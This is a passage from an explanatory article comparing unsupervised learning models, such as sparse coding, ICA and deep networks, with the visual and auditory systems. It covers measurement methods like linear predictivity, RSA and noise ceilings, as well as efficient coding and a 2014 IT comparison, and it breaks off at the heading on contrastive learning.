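# Unsupervised learning models compared with biological vision and hearing

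## What is compared, and how a match is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Some networks learn from photographs, video or sound that have no labels such as "cat" or "speech". Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have compared activity inside these networks with activity recorded in the visual and auditory systems of animals and people, and they have often found a resemblance. Many researchers treat the resemblance as a clue to how brains learn, because animals and people also do most of their seeing and hearing without labels.

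How useful a match between a model and the brain is as a clue depends on which part of the brain the study recorded and how, which layer of which network it used, and what formula produced the score.

### The ventral stream and the auditory pathway

Most of the visual comparisons concern the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. Signals travel from the retina to a relay in the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus, then to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. They then pass through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the delay at about 10 milliseconds per area. A first wave of image-specific activity reaches much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye.

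Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the pattern of light to which it responds. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026), V1 neurons respond to short edges at a particular orientation, V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes. The fields also grow along this stream, and studies of IT report average widths between about 10 and 25 degrees of visual angle.

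DiCarlo and colleagues describe what the stream does as untangling. Two photographs of one car, from the front and from the side, excite very different sets of cells in the retina, and the responses to cars overlap heavily with the responses to everything else. The stream rearranges the information in these responses until a simple weighted sum of neural responses can separate cars from other things. It cannot add information about the car. A few hundred IT neurons are enough for this separation, even with moderate changes in the object's position or size. Single IT neurons separate objects less well, since most of them respond to many different objects. The likely human counterpart of monkey IT is a region around the lateral occipital cortex, though the correspondence is not firmly established.

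Auditory signals pass through more stations on their way to the cortex than visual signals do. Quimby, Wei and colleagues (2023) trace the route in *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway*. A membrane inside the cochlea is narrow and stiff at one end and wide and slack at the other, so high frequencies move the stiff end most and low frequencies the slack end. Position along the membrane thus stands for frequency. The auditory nerve carries the signal to the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem. The superior olivary complex then compares signals from the two ears, which helps to locate the source, and the inferior colliculus in the midbrain merges the brainstem signals. The signal then goes to the medial geniculate body of the thalamus and on to the primary auditory cortex in the temporal lobe.

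Each of these stages preserves the map of frequency. Timing also matters, because nerve fibres fire in step with the sound wave below roughly 3 kilohertz. In the cortex, many neurons respond to several separate frequencies or to harmonically related ones, so an auditory neuron's receptive field is a pattern of sound that may extend over both frequency and time.

### What the recordings capture

What a study compares with a network is a recording of a brain, and the common methods record rather different things.

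Electrodes record the electrical spikes of single neurons or small clusters with millisecond timing. They have to be inserted into the tissue, so most such data come from animals. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) uses one large dataset of two macaques' responses to more than 22,000 images of objects.

In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons containing a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. The glow follows the spikes fairly well. *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* found a correlation of 0.82 between the two in mice, from 54 measurements on only four cells. The method covers many neurons at once, but *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses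 in macaque V1* notes that it reaches only the superficial layers of the cortex and that its signal is too slow for the fast part of a response. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared calcium imaging with electrodes in the visual cortex of awake mice and stressed that neither gives a complete, unbiased sample of the neurons there.

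Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but the blood response does not peak until 4 to 5 seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. fMRI takes its measurements in voxels, small blocks of tissue, often several millimetres across, that each contain a great many neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, has the opposite strengths. In *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) rate its timing as good and its ability to locate the source as poor.

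Some studies use both fMRI and MEG. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom viewed about 10,000 natural scenes, and MEG recordings of four people who viewed 22,500 images. They used the fMRI data to study where in the cortex a network layer fits best, and the MEG data to study when.

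### Architecture, training data and objective

The networks in these comparisons are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The lowest layer takes its numbers from the image or sound itself. A layer's pattern of activity in response to an input is its representation of that input, and serves as the counterpart to the activity of a population of neurons.

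Three choices determine what a trained network computes. The first is its architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes, for each image, how much each patch should draw on every other. In the DINOv3 family of vision networks that Raugel and colleagues trained, sizes range from 21 million weights in 12 layers to 7 billion in 40. The second choice is the training data, also called the visual diet when the system is a visual one.

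The third is the objective, the quantity that training makes the network raise or lower. If the objective is an error $L$, each training step calculates how $L$ would change with each weight $w$ and moves the weight a little way in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The rule is the same for every objective, and only $L$ differs.

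Supervised learning uses examples paired with answers, usually labels written by people. The standard example in vision is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Unsupervised learning uses sensory data without labels or reward. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which the target comes from the data itself, such as a hidden patch of an image or the next frame of a video.

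The main types of unsupervised objective are reconstructive, contrastive and predictive. A reconstructive objective penalises the difference between an input and the network's reconstruction of it from a restricted code. A contrastive objective pulls together the representations of two views of one input, such as two crops of a photograph, and pushes apart those of different inputs. A predictive objective penalises errors in predicting a missing part of the data, often the future, from the part that is present. These types overlap, since a network that fills in the hidden patches of an image is both reconstructing and predicting. Contrastive networks are not always unsupervised. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, matches images with captions written by people.

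Ready-made networks tend to differ in architecture, data and objective at once, and Raugel and colleagues criticize much earlier work for this. A fair test of the objective keeps the architecture and data the same. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison among its 47 models. Some networks of one convolutional design (ResNet) were trained on ImageNet with labels, and others were trained on the same images with a contrastive objective called SimCLR.

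### Linear predictivity

Suppose a network layer has 1,000 units and a study has recorded 200 neurons. There is no obvious way to match individual units to individual neurons. Linear predictivity instead fits a weighted sum of the model's activations to brain responses, then scores how well it predicts responses to inputs held out from the fit.

Put the activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per image and one column per unit, and the brain responses in a matrix $Y$ with one row per image and one column per neuron or voxel. Ridge regression, the usual method, looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

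$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes large weights, with strength $\lambda$. The minimum has an exact solution, $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The penalty is needed because a layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli. Höfling and colleagues fitted their models on 1,000 short video clips, each described by 5,919 numbers. Without a penalty, a regression with that many weights can fit the training responses exactly, including their noise, and then predict responses to new clips poorly. The researchers used the data to choose $\lambda$ from 19 values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{9}$, and scored the result on 102 clips not used in the fit.

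The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses across the held-out stimuli, averaged over neurons or voxels. Some studies, including the one by Höfling and colleagues, report the share of variance explained ($R^2$) instead. The two can disagree because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, whereas $R^2$ falls when the scale is wrong and can be negative. Researchers must also choose which layer of the network to compare, since any of them may match a given brain area. Careful studies pick the best layer on one set of stimuli and report its score on another.

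A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's unit activities can predict the recorded responses well, but no unit has to behave like any particular neuron.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed another way around the problem of matching units to neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) finds which stimuli produce similar responses within each system, then compares these similarities between the systems, without pairing units with neurons or fitting weights.

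Three images and four neurons are enough to show the steps. The numbers here are invented.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The cat and dog rows have a correlation of 0.8, and subtracting this from 1 gives a dissimilarity of 0.2. The dog and the car have a correlation of 0, so their dissimilarity is 1.0. The cat and the car have a correlation of −0.6, so theirs is 1.6. These three values fill the brain area's dissimilarity matrix. The same calculation gives a network layer's matrix, and the layer can have any number of units because the next step uses only the dissimilarities. Here are the brain area's values beside those of two imaginary networks.

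| Pair | Brain area | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog and car | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The last step is to correlate the columns, usually by rank. Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the brain area, so it scores 1. Network B puts them in a different order and scores −0.5, perhaps because it responds mainly to backgrounds and the dog and the car were both photographed on a road, while the cat was photographed on a sofa.

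Three pairs can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect score would occur by chance one time in six. The number of pairs grows quickly as images are added, though. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrate the method with 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs. They prefer ranks because a brain recording may stretch or compress the true distances.

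The type of rank correlation can change which model scores best. Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known model, then tested several models, including the true one, against those data. With Spearman's correlation, two models that only sorted the images into categories scored higher than the true model. The true model scored highest with Kendall's $\tau_A$, which treats tied ranks differently.

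Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a layer's responses without reweighting its units. If 1 unit in 1,000 separates animals from objects, a regression can give that unit a large weight, whereas RSA counts it as only one of the thousand. The two methods therefore measure different things. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that RSA separated families of models better than linear predictivity, the regression method, did. Researchers have since proposed stricter comparisons than either.

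### The noise ceiling and the untrained baseline

A raw score of 0.42 might be poor or excellent. Brain recordings are noisy: the same image, presented twice, never gives quite the same response. No model can predict the noise, so even a perfect one would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score that any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. For a correlation, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, derive it as

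$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the true responses}}{\text{variance of the measured responses}}}$$

where both variances are taken across stimuli.

Nobody can observe the true responses, so researchers estimate the ratio inside the square root from repeated presentations. They split the repetitions of each image into two halves and correlate the halves. If this correlation, $r$, is 0.325, a standard correction for each half containing only half the data, $2r/(1+r)$, raises it to 0.49. The ceiling is the square root of that estimate, 0.70. A model with a raw correlation of 0.42 therefore reaches 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60 of the ceiling.

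Squaring that 0.60 gives 0.36, so the same model explains 36% of the variance that any model could explain. Because "60%" and "36%" can describe the same result, it helps to check which quantity a paper reports. A normalised score of 1 is also harder to reach than it looks, because the formula assumes unlimited data for fitting the weights, which real experiments never have.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling from a group of people. The upper bound comes from correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average over everyone, including that person, which inflates the correlation. The lower bound leaves that person out of the average. The field needs a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and better recordings if the best one reaches a ceiling that is far below 1.

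A related benchmark is how well one person's brain recordings predict another's. Höfling and colleagues score each person's recordings against those of another person, or against the average of the rest of the group, and compare the models' scores with these. This benchmark is a reference point rather than a true ceiling. A model can exceed it because the second person's recordings are also noisy, while a network's activations are not.

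At the other end of the scale sits the untrained baseline, the score of the same network with random weights. It shows what architecture alone supplies, and this is often more than nothing. Raugel and colleagues found that their largest network had an average raw correlation of 0.03 with fMRI responses before any training and 0.09 after it. Training tripled the score, but a third of the final figure was there at the start. (Both figures are averages over a great many voxels, most of them poorly predicted; the best voxel reached 0.45.)

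The baseline also depends on the brain area. Using RSA, Mehta and Bonner found that an untrained network matched macaque V1 better than any of their trained ones, but in higher areas it fell behind networks trained on suitable categories. They attribute the V1 result to convolution and pooling (merging neighbouring responses), which are part of the architecture and act on an image even before training. A V1 match reported without an untrained baseline is therefore weak evidence about any training objective.

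### Three meanings of "the objective a brain optimises"

A programmer specifies an artificial network's objective in code, but a brain has no such code, and writers who say that a brain "optimises" something may mean quite different things.

A comparison may concern what the brain's code is efficient at. For instance, a study could find that V1 represents natural images with very few neurons active at a time. This finding would be about the finished code, and would hold whether the code came from genes or from experience.

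Or they may mean what evolution selected for. DiCarlo and colleagues note that survival, finding food and dealing with others all depend on recognising objects quickly and accurately. Selection acts on behaviour over generations, and it can build useful wiring into an animal before the animal opens its eyes.

The remaining possibility is the quantity that is reduced during an animal's lifetime by changes in its synapses, the connections between neurons. DiCarlo and colleagues speculate that these changes follow an unsupervised learning rule throughout the ventral stream. Almost nothing that an animal sees comes with a label, but images that arrive close together in time usually come from the same object. DiCarlo and colleagues cite evidence that the ventral stream uses this closeness in time to make IT responses tolerant of changes in an object's appearance.

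On that account, the question of what IT optimises has three correct answers, one for each meaning. Evolution selected for recognising objects, the synapses adjust so that successive images evoke similar responses, and the finished code makes it easy to tell objects apart with a weighted sum.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. A model that derives V1-like receptive fields from the statistics of natural images is mainly evidence about the efficiency of the code. Recordings from very young infants can help to show what was in place before much experience. Recording the same animal before and after it has seen something new helps to show what synapses are doing. The most familiar kind of result is a match between a trained network and an adult's cortex. It compares the two after training and development are complete, and researchers have used it to support all three claims.

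Researchers usually reason that if a network trained on objective X resembles a brain area, preferably more closely than networks trained on other objectives do, then the brain optimises X. In *Brain-Score*, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the primate visual system, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) explicitly state a broader version of the premise, that the networks that function most like the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. The narrower conclusion about X follows only if the resemblance comes from the objective, and not from the architecture, the training images or the scoring method. It must also be unlikely that a brain with some other objective would have arrived at the same representation.

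## Sparse coding and the first stages of sight and hearing

The earliest successful matches between unsupervised learning and the brain were between single-layer models and either V1 or the auditory nerve. This work goes back to the question of what sensory neurons are for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared sensory researchers to people who study a bird's wing without knowing about flight, and who would learn little by looking at it more closely. He proposed that sensory neurons remove redundancy from the signals they pass on.

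Suppose two neurons each fire half the time. Each one alone carries 1 bit of information. If they always fire together, the pair still carries only 1 bit, and the second neuron adds nothing. For any two outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$H(u_1,u_2) = H(u_1) + H(u_2) - I(u_1;u_2)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of information in bits, and $I$ is the mutual information, the part that the two outputs share. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems represent natural signals with as little waste of this kind as possible. Natural images contain a great deal of it. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, and an edge is a whole row of points where the brightness changes together.

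In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow held that his original idea was right about the importance of redundancy but put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so it can hardly be saving neurons.

The simplest way to reduce redundancy is to remove correlations between pairs of outputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It fails as a model of V1 because its filters spread across the whole image patch, and most of them resemble no known cortical receptive field. PCA filters from photographs look identical to those from images that have the same mix of coarse and fine detail but scrambled phases, even though the scrambled images look like noise and have no edges. Pairwise correlations carry no information about where edges are,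 so an objective that uses only correlations cannot produce edge detectors.

### Learning a sparse code for images

The scrambled-phase result comes from the 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, which also gave the first convincing alternative. Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image needs only a few descriptors out of a large set. They modelled an image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of small patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, called basis functions, with a coefficient $a_i$ for each. The coefficients are the code, and training lowers the cost

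$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting its strength and $\sigma$ its scale.

The penalty is lower when a code puts its activity into one unit instead of spreading it over two. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length as vectors, so a penalty on squares, like the one in ridge regression, would be the same for both. The absolute-value penalty, $S(a) = |a|$, is 1 for the first and 1.42 for the second. The penalty that Olshausen and Field used for their main result, $\log(1 + a^2)$, is 0.69 for the first and 0.82 for the second. They tried three such functions and got similar results from all of them.

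Learning alternates between two steps. The first keeps the basis functions fixed and finds the best coefficients for one patch. Each unit receives a drive that depends on how well its basis function matches the patch. Units with overlapping basis functions compete, and the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. Once the coefficients have settled, the second step changes the basis functions:

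$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(I - \hat I)\big\rangle$$

Here $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is a step size, and the angle brackets mean an average over patches. Each basis function moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to how active its unit was. Olshausen and Field rescaled the basis functions during training. Without this, training could lower the penalty by making every basis function larger and every coefficient smaller.

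They trained the model on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The 192 basis functions had settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all were localised, covering a small part of the patch; oriented, like a short edge or bar; and bandpass, responding to detail at a particular scale. Simple cells in V1, which act roughly as linear filters of the image, have all three properties.

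Training also made the code sparser. A standard measure of sparsity is kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when most values are near zero and a few are large. Kurtosis rose from 7 with random basis functions to 20 after training. It was already above zero before training because the penalty produces some sparsity whatever the basis functions are.

Olshausen and Field checked whether the algorithm would find edges in any kind of image by testing it on artificial images with a known sparse structure. It learned single-pixel basis functions from images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings. The edge filters therefore depend on the training images as well as on the objective. The model left much of V1 unexplained, including cells that prefer one direction of motion and complex cells, whose responses are strongly nonlinear.

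### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, sought coefficients that were statistically independent, which sparse coding does not require. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if $u_1$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $u_2$ is its square, the two are uncorrelated, but $u_1$ completely determines $u_2$.

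Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each patch $x$ as a mixture of unknown independent causes and looks for a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs $u = Wx$ recover them. Bell and Sejnowski passed each output through an S-shaped function $g$, which squeezes it into the range 0 to 1, and adjusted $W$ to maximise the joint entropy of the results. With a limited range, joint entropy is highest when every output spreads evenly over its range and no two share any information. For each patch, this amounts to raising

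$$\log|\det W| + \sum_i \log g'(u_i)$$

where $g'$ is the slope of $g$.

Written this way, the objective is close to that of sparse coding. With the logistic function that Bell and Sejnowski used, $-\log g'(u)$ is nearly equal to $|u|$ when $|u|$ is large, so the second term acts as a sparsity penalty. The first term stops the filters from shrinking to nothing or duplicating one another, since the determinant is zero when two filters are the same. The objective has no reconstruction error term because there are as many filters as pixels and $W$ is invertible, so the code loses no information.

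Sparse coding still differs from this form of ICA. It can use more units than pixels, giving an overcomplete code, which Olshausen and Field (1997) explored in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. It can also ignore directions in which images hardly vary.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four natural scenes. The filters were again localised and mostly oriented, and their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA on the same images. Most responded to very fine detail, unlike Olshausen and Field's, which covered several scales. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen and Field's images, which had been filtered differently, it also produced basis functions at several scales. At least part of the difference in scale therefore came from how the photographs were prepared, not from the algorithms' different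 objectives.

Neither algorithm is an obvious model of how synapses change. In ICA, the change in each weight depends on signals fed back from the other outputs, which Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged may be biologically implausible. Their claim that simple cells can be seen as reducing redundancy concerns only the efficiency of the finished code, and they argued that it holds whether or not any brain uses such a rule.

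### Filters learned from sound

If efficient coding is a general principle, it should also apply to hearing. Lewicki (2002) applied ICA to short segments of natural sound and found that the learned filters depended heavily on the kind of sound. Animal vocalisations produced long filters, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies. Environmental sounds, such as snapping twigs, produced brief filters whose bandwidth increased with their frequency. Only a mixture of the two produced filters whose bandwidth varied with frequency roughly as it does in the auditory nerve.

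ICA has to cut sound into blocks of fixed length, and a click or the start of a word may fall across a boundary. Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, removed the blocks. They modelled a sound $x(t)$ as a sum of short waveforms, called kernels, each of which can start at any time:

$$x(t) = \sum_m \sum_i s_i^m\,\phi_m(t - \tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t)$$

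Here $\phi_m$ is a kernel, $\tau_i^m$ is the time of its $i$-th use, $s_i^m$ is the strength of that use, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Each use stands for a burst of spikes in a small group of nerve fibres.

The encoding step finds the kernel and time that best match the sound, subtracts that piece, and repeats on the remainder until the best match falls below a threshold. The learning step has the same form as in sparse coding. It moves each kernel towards the part of the sound that the code missed at the times when that kernel was used. Kernels can also grow longer or shorter. The algorithm learns the shape of the kernels, but its equation assumes discrete events from the start. *Neurobiology* (2006), a commentary in *Nature*, was therefore too generous in crediting the algorithm with discovering that the sparsest code for sound consists of brief, spike-like events.

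Smith and Lewicki started 30 kernels as random noise and trained them on recordings of spoken English sentences. All 30 developed a sharp onset and a gradual decay. The filters of auditory nerve fibres have the same asymmetry. Researchers measure these filters by playing noise to an animal and averaging the sound that came before each spike. Smith and Lewicki found a cat nerve fibre with a similar filter for every kernel. The correlation was above 0.8 for 25 kernels and above 0.5 for the other five.

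The researchers picked the closest fibre for each kernel from a large collection and aligned the two by hand, so those correlations are best cases. The comparison of whole populations is better evidence because it involved no hand-matching. Plotted against frequency, the bandwidths of the learned kernels follow the same trend as those of the nerve fibres, including changes in slope at the low and high ends.

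In 2006, Smith and Lewicki followed up with natural sounds instead of speech. Zhang (2018), in the lecture *Efficient auditory coding*, describes their training set as a mixture of mammalian vocalisations, brief environmental sounds such as cracking twigs, and ambient sounds such as rain. The mixture produced kernels much like the cat's filters, while kernels trained on vocalisations alone or environmental sounds alone matched the auditory nerve less well. The match therefore depends on which mix the modeller chooses, which is a weak point in the argument because nobody knows the mix of sounds to which mammalian ears adapted.

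Speech is an exception because it matches the cat's auditory nerve without being mixed with other sounds. This is probably because speech is already a mixture, with vowels that resemble animal calls and consonants that resemble snaps and rustles. Cats did not evolve to understand speech, so Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech came to suit the ears that mammals already had. The original analyses used only American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages Across the World are Efficiently Coded by the Auditory System*, compared other languages with the same kind of nerve data and found that the auditory system codes them efficiently too.

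### The shapes of real V1 receptive fields

Early comparisons with V1 relied mostly on averages and on how the filters looked. Ringach (2002) ran a more demanding test in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He mapped 70 simple cells in anaesthetised macaques, after discarding another 37 measurements because the eyes might have moved.

A Gabor function, which is a grating under a bell-shaped envelope, fits most of these fields well. If the grating has frequency $f$ and the envelope has widths $\sigma_x$ across the stripes and $\sigma_y$ along them, two numbers describe the field's shape:

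$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

These two values give the envelope's size in cycles of the grating, and do not depend on the field's position, orientation or overall scale. When both are near zero, the envelope is too small to contain stripes and the field is a round blob. At larger values, the field has several long stripes.

The macaque cells' receptive fields ranged continuously from blobs to stripes. Ringach plotted filters from ICA and sparse coding on the same axes. The ICA filters clustered in a small region and the sparse-coding filters were somewhat more spread out, but nearly all of both had more stripes than the real cells. Neither method produced more than a few blobs, which are common in monkey V1. There was a hint of this in the 1996 paper, whose basis functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in real simple cells. A narrower bandwidth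 goes with more stripes.

Ringach did not conclude that efficient coding was wrong. The predicted shapes depend on the modeller's choice of images, filtering and fitting algorithm, and nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. Squared error may also be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction, or simple cells may not represent the full image. Ringach put the measurements online as a benchmark.

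In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2006) responded to the challenge by changing the penalty. Earlier models used what they call soft sparseness, which limits average activity, but Rehn and Sommer used hard sparseness, which limits the number of active neurons. For example, the code (0.995, 0.1) has the same length as (1, 0) and only a slightly higher absolute-value penalty, at 1.095 against 1, but it has two active units instead of one, so the hard penalty doubles. Because a weak response adds as much to the hard penalty as a strong one, each unit tends to respond strongly or not at all.

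With this change, Rehn and Sommer's network produced a range of shapes, including blobs, that matched the distributions recorded in both cat and monkey. This is a success for sparse coding, though Rehn and Sommer knew which distribution they had to match when they chose the new penalty. Soft-penalty models with about four times as many units as pixels also produce shapes that look similarly varied, but without the same quantitative check against recordings. The shape data therefore rule out some versions of the objective, but they do not distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the number of units.

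### When an objective has only one solution

All these comparisons assume that an objective makes a definite prediction. Training usually finds a good solution, but there is no guarantee that it is the best one or that other equally good solutions would look similar. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) worked out when such guarantees are possible.

In a convex problem, the function being minimized is shaped like a single bowl, so any local minimum is also a global one. Problems like sparse coding are not convex in the activities of individual neurons. Swapping two neurons leaves a code just as good, but averaging the original and swapped versions usually gives a bad code, so the function has at least two separate low points. Dorrell and colleagues proved that a large family of efficient-coding problems, including modified forms of sparse coding that allow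 no negative activity, is convex when a code is described by the dot products between its responses to each pair of stimuli. These dot products form a table much like the ones in representational similarity analysis, and swapping neurons does not change it.

A second result is that the tuning of single neurons can reflect what the population optimises, because firing rates cannot be negative. Without that constraint, one could often rotate a population code, replacing each neuron's response with a blend of several, without changing any dot product. Single-cell receptive fields would then reveal little about the objective. If one stimulus excites only neuron A and another excites only neuron B, any rotation that blends them pushes some response below zero. But if A and B always fire together, a small rotation keeps both responses non-negative, so their individual tuning is arbitrary. Dorrell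 and colleagues show more generally that when the responses of different neurons differ enough, every optimal code contains the same neurons, perhaps in a different order.

They also solved one case completely. Many retinal neurons come in pairs, with ON cells that signal increases in light and OFF cells that signal decreases. For a quantity $I$ that is never negative, such as the strength of a feature, the model needs only ON cells once

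$$P(I=0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets are averages. If the feature, when present, is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1, the threshold is 3/7. A feature that is absent more than about 43% of the time needs one channel, and a more common one needs two. This fits the contrast between the dense code of the retina and the sparser code of the cortex.

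The proofs require more neurons than stimuli and do not yield a practical algorithm for finding the optimum. Dorrell and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows the conditions under which sparse coding produces Gabor filters, so the field's best-known result still rests on simulation.

### Similar filters from different objectives

Work on V1 suggests that different objectives can lead to the same code. A proof that an objective has one optimal code does not rule this out. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, trained a model to represent an image separately from its shifts in position, and also obtained localised, oriented fields. Bell and Sejnowski cite the BCM rule for synaptic change, which gives oriented and somewhat localised fields on natural images. Learning to predict the next moment of a video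 also produces such fields, and networks trained with supervision to name objects develop Gabor-like filters in their early layers.

The objectives agree because edges are one of the main ways natural images differ from random noise with the same pairwise correlations. PCA cannot detect this difference, but the objectives that succeed are all sensitive to it in some form. An edge filter in a trained network is therefore good evidence that the training used more than pairwise correlations, but poor evidence of which objective it used. A match to V1 may not even require training, given the results from Mehta and Bonner's untrained network.

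## Object-selective cortex: from a failed comparison to parity with labelled training

The first large comparison of models with IT cortex favoured supervised over unsupervised learning. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with IT in people and monkeys. The best match came from a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no unsupervised model matched human IT nearly as well. By 2022, two research groups had trained networks without labels, and these networks matched the ventral stream about as well as those trained with labels.

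### The 2014 comparison

The test used 96 colour pictures of isolated objects. Half showed the faces and bodies of people and animals, and half showed inanimate things. Four people viewed the pictures in an fMRI scanner, and two monkeys viewed 92 of them during cell recordings. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte scored the models by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using Kendall's $\tau_A$ as the correlation measure.

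These models used limited forms of unsupervised learning. VisNet has four layers and learns by a trace rule, which ties a unit's learning to its recent activity, so that images seen in succession come to evoke similar responses. HMAX alternates between layers that compare the image with stored templates and layers that keep only the strongest response among neighbours, which makes the output tolerant of small shifts. It learns only by collecting templates from images. Two of the other models were related to HMAX. The fifth, from computer vision, sorted local image features into 200 clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred. All five learned from the same 884 images. Unlike the labelled network, none of them adjusted many layers together to reduce a single error.

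| Model | Training | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisNet | 884 images, no labels | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| HMAX with labels | 884 images, labels | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Two-stage convolutional network | none (random filters) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| HMAX, all layers | 884 images, no labels | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 27 weaker models combined | mixed | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 1.2 million images, labels | 0.24 | 0.29 |

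The noise ceiling for human IT lay between 0.26 and 0.48, and even the deep network fell just short of the lower bound. The deep network significantly outperformed the combination of weaker models in humans but not in monkeys.

The weaker models mainly lacked grouping by category. Several put human faces close together, as one would expect of pictures that look alike, but none grouped human faces with animal faces or separated animate from inanimate things, as IT does. Category divisions accounted for about 40% of the variance in human IT's dissimilarities and for less than 16% in any of the weaker models.

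Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had to add to the deep network for it to reach the noise ceiling. They trained three classifiers on its seventh layer (animate or inanimate, face or not, body or not), then fitted one weight to each classifier and each layer so that the combination matched human IT. The combination scored 0.38 on images left out of the fit. The same procedure lowered the weaker models' combined score from 0.17 to 0.13, which suggests that those models lacked the necessary features rather than merely having them in the wrong proportions.

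The paper concludes that explaining IT requires features trained with labels. The comparison does not support a claim that strong, because the deep network also differed from the unsupervised models in architecture and had about 1,400 times as many training images. Labels gave no visible advantage when there were only 884 images to learn from. The two models that used labels on those images both scored lower in human IT than the full HMAX model did without them. Nobody had yet tested the most informative case, a deep network trained on a million images without labels.

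### How contrastive learning works

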